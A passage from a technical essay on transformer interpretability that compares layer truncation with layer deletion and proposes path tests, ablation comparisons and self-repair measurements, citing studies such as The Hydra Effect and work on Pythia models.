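The position of the cut may matter too. In the five model families where adjacent layers counteract each other, Patrawala and colleagues found an average cosine of about −0.2 between the writes of neighbouring layers. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the network, and most of the reversal came from the next layer. A cut after layer 16 could therefore leave material in the residual stream that layer 17 would have removed. Comparing cuts after layers 15, 16 and 17 would show how much the position matters. GPT-2 lacks this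 pattern, which may be one reason the logit lens works better on it than on many other models.

Narrow tasks can also mislead. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) tested six Pythia models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The paper applied the logit lens at each layer and measured how much higher "Mary" scored than "John". In the four smallest models, this gap was larger at some intermediate layer than at the end, so on this measure alone, a model truncated at that layer would look better than the full one.

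### Deletion elsewhere and equal finetuning

A model cut after layer 24 might do badly simply because it has lost a quarter of its layers. Deleting other sets of eight consecutive layers, such as 17 to 24, 24 to 31, or several chosen at random, would test whether the late layers matter more than others. If every deletion does about as much harm as truncation, the late layers matter no more than the rest. If the model works without layers 24 to 31 but not without 25 to 32, it depends heavily on the final layer.

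The best layers to delete depend on whether a linear map replaces them. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, tested every possible choice of layer groups, about 53,000 shortened models from four families, with and without such a map. The best layers to remove were spread out without the map but formed a single block with it. Methods that chose layers without accounting for the map missed the best result by up to 189%. A truncated model with a trained map should therefore be compared with the deletions that work best with a map.

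Every shortened model should also be finetuned on the same texts, for the same number of tokens, with the same number of trainable weights. The full model should get the same finetuning, since new text can raise or lower its scores too. Differences in training data can easily hide the effect of which layers are missing. For example, changing the answers in the training data greatly helped the shortened models of Shrestha and colleagues. Each model needs its own learning rate, however, because a rate that suits one model can ruin another.

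### Comparison with a shallow model

A 16-layer model trained from scratch is a good baseline for the first 16 layers of a 32-layer network, because its layers are trained to produce the answer themselves. In the 32-layer network, the first 16 layers only have to produce something that the next 16 can use. If the truncated network matches the shallow model, its early layers have become a complete model despite this difference in training. If it does much worse, training from scratch is the better way to get a 16-layer model.

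In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison for block deletion followed by long retraining. They trained a 32-layer model with the Llama 3.1 8B architecture on 200 billion tokens. They then removed the 16 consecutive layers whose removal raised the loss least, and trained the remaining layers on another 50 billion tokens. The table compares the result with 16-layer models trained from scratch.

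| 16-layer model | Training tokens | WikiText-2 perplexity | Average accuracy on eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 50 billion | 10.77 | 60.7% |
| From the 32-layer model | 200 billion before deletion, 50 billion after | 9.41 | 64.4% |
| From scratch | 250 billion | 9.01 | 66.2% |

With 50 billion tokens of training each, the model with inherited layers was clearly better. But the shallow model trained on all 250 billion tokens was better still. It also took roughly 40% less computation, assuming that computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters, because it didn't require training the larger network. With equal training, inherited layers helped less when only eight or four layers remained, and hardly at all with two.

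Starting from the remaining layers therefore helped at first, but the result was no better than a shallow model with enough training. The experiment doesn't test truncation, because the deleted block didn't have to include the last layers. The retraining also used fifty billion tokens, at least 150 times as many as Gromov and colleagues used for healing, so the retrained model may have little in common with the layers it started from.

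Two other studies made similar comparisons. *Inheritune*, the method in *When Attention Collapses* (2024), starts a small GPT-2 model from layers of a larger one. These models needed about half as many training steps as models of the same size trained from scratch to reach the same validation loss. *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* describes a comparison without finetuning, on language modelling, translation and summarisation. Networks trained with layer dropout still beat smaller networks trained from scratch after losing layers, at a range of depths. Networks trained without it did poorly after losing layers.

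Inherited layers therefore help when the network is trained to work at its new depth, either before or after the cut. These comparisons don't test the truncation claim, which is about an ordinary network that loses all its late layers and gets no further training.

### Testing the subset claim

For the subset claim, pick a late layer $m$, say layer 28 of 32, and a set $S$ of earlier layers. Run the model normally and record every write. Then give layer 28 an edited copy of its input:

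$$x_S = h_0 + \sum_{j\in S} g_j + \sum_{j<m,\; j\notin S} \bar g_j$$

where $\bar g_j$ is the average write of layer $j$ over a separate set of texts. The edit has to cover every token position, because attention in layer 28 also reads the streams of other tokens. All the other layers receive their normal input.

A possible score compares the write that results with the normal one:

$$F(S) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_m(h_{m-1}) - g_m(x_S)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_m(h_{m-1}) - \bar g_m\rVert^2}$$

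The score is 1 if layer 28 writes exactly what it normally does, and 0 if its write is no closer to the normal one than the layer's average write is.

There are 17,550 ways to choose four of the 27 earlier layers, few enough to try them all on a small sample of text. For larger sets, one can start with the best single layer and keep adding whichever layer raises the score most. The final score should be measured on text not used in the search, because the best of 17,550 sets will have scored highest partly by chance.

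Random sets of four layers provide the comparison. If layer 28 responded linearly to the 27 earlier writes, these varied equally and independently, and the embedding had no effect, any four layers would score 4/27, or about 0.15. The random sets should also match the chosen set in the total size of their writes, because four layers with large writes will tend to score well whatever layer 28 reads. Kim and Lim similarly controlled for size by comparing connected components with random vectors of the same length.

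The claim would be well supported if, for most late layers, four earlier layers gave a score of at least 0.8 while matched random sets scored below 0.4. It would fail if reaching 0.8 took more than half of the earlier layers, or if the best sets scored only slightly higher than the random ones. The experiment should also put the edited writes back into the stream and measure the model's loss, because a small change in a write can change a digit in the answer. If layers 17 to 32 all use their own small sets at once, the loss should rise by no more than 0.1.

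The opposite edit, averaging the layers in $S$ and keeping the rest, is just as important. If layer 28 still writes nearly the same vector, the other layers can supply the same information, so it would be wrong to say that layer 28 depends mainly on $S$. Knittel and Pfister acknowledge this gap in their test of individual neurons, which shows that a small set of components is enough to determine when a neuron is active, but not that the neuron needs that set.

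Normalisation complicates the test slightly. An input made mostly of averages usually has a smaller norm than a real one, so normalisation magnifies whatever remains. Running the test once with the new normalisation factor and once with the original, which Knittel and Pfister kept, would show whether the choice affects the result.

### Direct and indirect dependence

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines two effects of changing a component. The *direct effect* is the change in the output when every other component keeps its normal value. The *total effect* also includes the changes that pass through other components. The paper applies these definitions to the model's final scores, but the same distinction works for a late layer's write.

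The path test above measures direct dependence, because layers 1 to 27 run normally and only layer 28 receives the edited input. A test of total dependence would replace the writes outside $S$ with their averages throughout the network and let the layers in $S$ respond to the change.

The two results can differ completely. If layer 28 reads only layer 20, which reads everything below it, then $S = \{20\}$ scores 1 in the direct test. In the total test, layer 20 receives only the embedding and averages, so its output changes, which changes layer 28's output.

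### What should replace a missing write?

Replacing a layer's output with zeros or an average can give later layers unfamiliar input. The third common replacement, called *resample ablation*, is the layer's output on another text. This is a vector the layer produces on real text, but it contains information about the wrong text.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compared zero, mean and resample ablation on attention heads in the last layer of Pythia-160M. They examined one head on the 2% of tokens where it most supported the right answer. Zero ablation shrank the final stream on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%. Zeroing a head in this layer could even raise the right token's score when the head had been supporting that token, because normalisation then magnified the rest of the stream.

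Even the amount of information that an ablation removes isn't constant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied pairs of true and false statements that differed in one detail. If a neuron has the value $a$ for one statement and $a'$ for its partner, they describe any replacement value $v$ as a dose:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{a + a' - 2v}{a' - a}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's signal about truth intact, 0 removes it, and −1 replaces it with the opposite signal. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 for a true statement and −1 for the paired false statement. Setting the neuron to zero gives the true statement a dose of −0.5, so the neuron now carries half of the signal for "false". It gives the false statement a dose of 0.5, which leaves half of the original signal.

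The same problem could affect whole layers, so a path test should use at least two kinds of replacement, averages and outputs from other texts. If both give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on the choice of replacement. For truncation, the version that trains only $b_l$ is a similar check.

### Self-repair

Later components can also compensate for a missing one, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath and colleagues studied it in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output from other prompts. In one example, when they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 raised the score of the original answer much more than usual. They call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLPs, which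 normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less.

Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score. When layer 23 was ablated, compensation explained 92% of the variance in how the effects of later layers changed. The model was trained without any form of dropout, so networks can develop self-repair without being trained with missing layers.

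Rushing and Nanda studied individual attention heads on general text. They define self-repair as the actual change in the right token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the score, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It varied greatly from token to token and was usually incomplete, though it sometimes more than made up for the loss.

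Part of the repair involves no later layer at all. Let $z$ be the right token's score, $\Delta d$ the change in the head's direct effect, and $Z$ and $Z'$ the numbers by which the final normalisation divides the stream before and after the ablation. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it, the score changes by

$$\Delta z = \Big(\frac{Z}{Z'} - 1\Big) z + \frac{Z}{Z'}\,\Delta d$$

If the score is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the stream so that $Z/Z' = 1.02$, the score changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of $-0.5$. Normalisation alone therefore offsets almost 40% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough guide.

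Self-repair may be weaker in larger models. Gupta and colleagues removed the attention heads that raise the correct name's score in their sentences, until the direct loss was 0.5 points. In Pythia 410M, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 points, slightly more than the loss. In Pythia 12B, it restored only about a quarter of the loss, leaving the score about 0.38 points lower. The smaller model has heads that normally lower the correct name's score by about 1.1 points, and they lowered it less after the removal. In the 12B model, such heads lower the score by only 0.2 points, so weakening them can restore much less.

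A quarter is far below the 70% in *The Hydra Effect*, although the models are of similar size. The two studies differ in the task, the parts removed and the kind of ablation, so neither figure is a general rate for large models.

The word "repair" may also suggest the wrong mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like compensation is opposition that existed before the ablation. They varied the dose of ablation in four models and measured 81 later neurons and similar units. The contributions of 68 changed roughly in proportion to the dose, and 52 of these opposed the original signal. Their opposition weakened as the signal did, and no unit had to switch on to replace the signal. They chose units whose output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold for other units or tasks.

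Backups also make it risky to choose $S$ by removing one layer at a time. In GPT-2 small, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested ways to identify eight attention heads known to take over when three others are removed. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone gave an AUROC of 0.60, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the three main heads were removed gave 0.94. Two earlier layers that can replace each other would both look unimportant when removed one at a time, so a path test has to edit sets of layers together.

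### Why truncation and deletion can disagree

Truncation leaves no later layers to compensate, so only the final normalisation remains of the mechanisms above. If layers 17 to 24 are deleted instead, layers 25 to 32 can still respond to the change. A 32-layer model could therefore still work after this deletion but fail when cut after layer 24, even though both versions have 24 layers.

Later layers may also respond badly to unfamiliar input and spoil a state that the readout could have used. Truncation removes components that suppress the right answer as well as those that support it, so on some tasks it could do less harm than deletion.

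A simple experiment would measure the net effect of the later layers' responses. Delete layers 17 to 24 and let layers 25 to 32 run on the altered stream. Then repeat the deletion, but add the writes that layers 25 to 32 produced in the full model:

$$h_{16} + \sum_{j=25}^{32} g_j(h_{j-1})$$

If the model predicts better when the late layers can respond, they compensate for some of the damage, and if it predicts worse, they add to it. The self-repair studies removed only single attention layers or sets of heads, so it is uncertain how much later layers can compensate for the removal of eight whole layers.

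### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Lens curve (logit lens at every layer) | How well the model truncated at each layer predicts existing text | How well it writes long answers, or whether the full model uses the early predictions |
| Probe | That a simple decoder can find certain information in a state | That the readout or the later layers can use that information |
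| Deletion without training | That the remaining layers can do the tested tasks together | That the early layers work alone, since later layers may compensate |
| Healed deletion | That the remaining layers can do the tasks after a given amount of training | What those layers could do before the training |
| Early exit | That some tokens need fewer layers under a given exit rule | That the model can do without its late layers on every token |
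| Path test | Which earlier writes are enough for a late layer to write nearly what it normally does | That the model could lose the other earlier layers, or any of the late ones |
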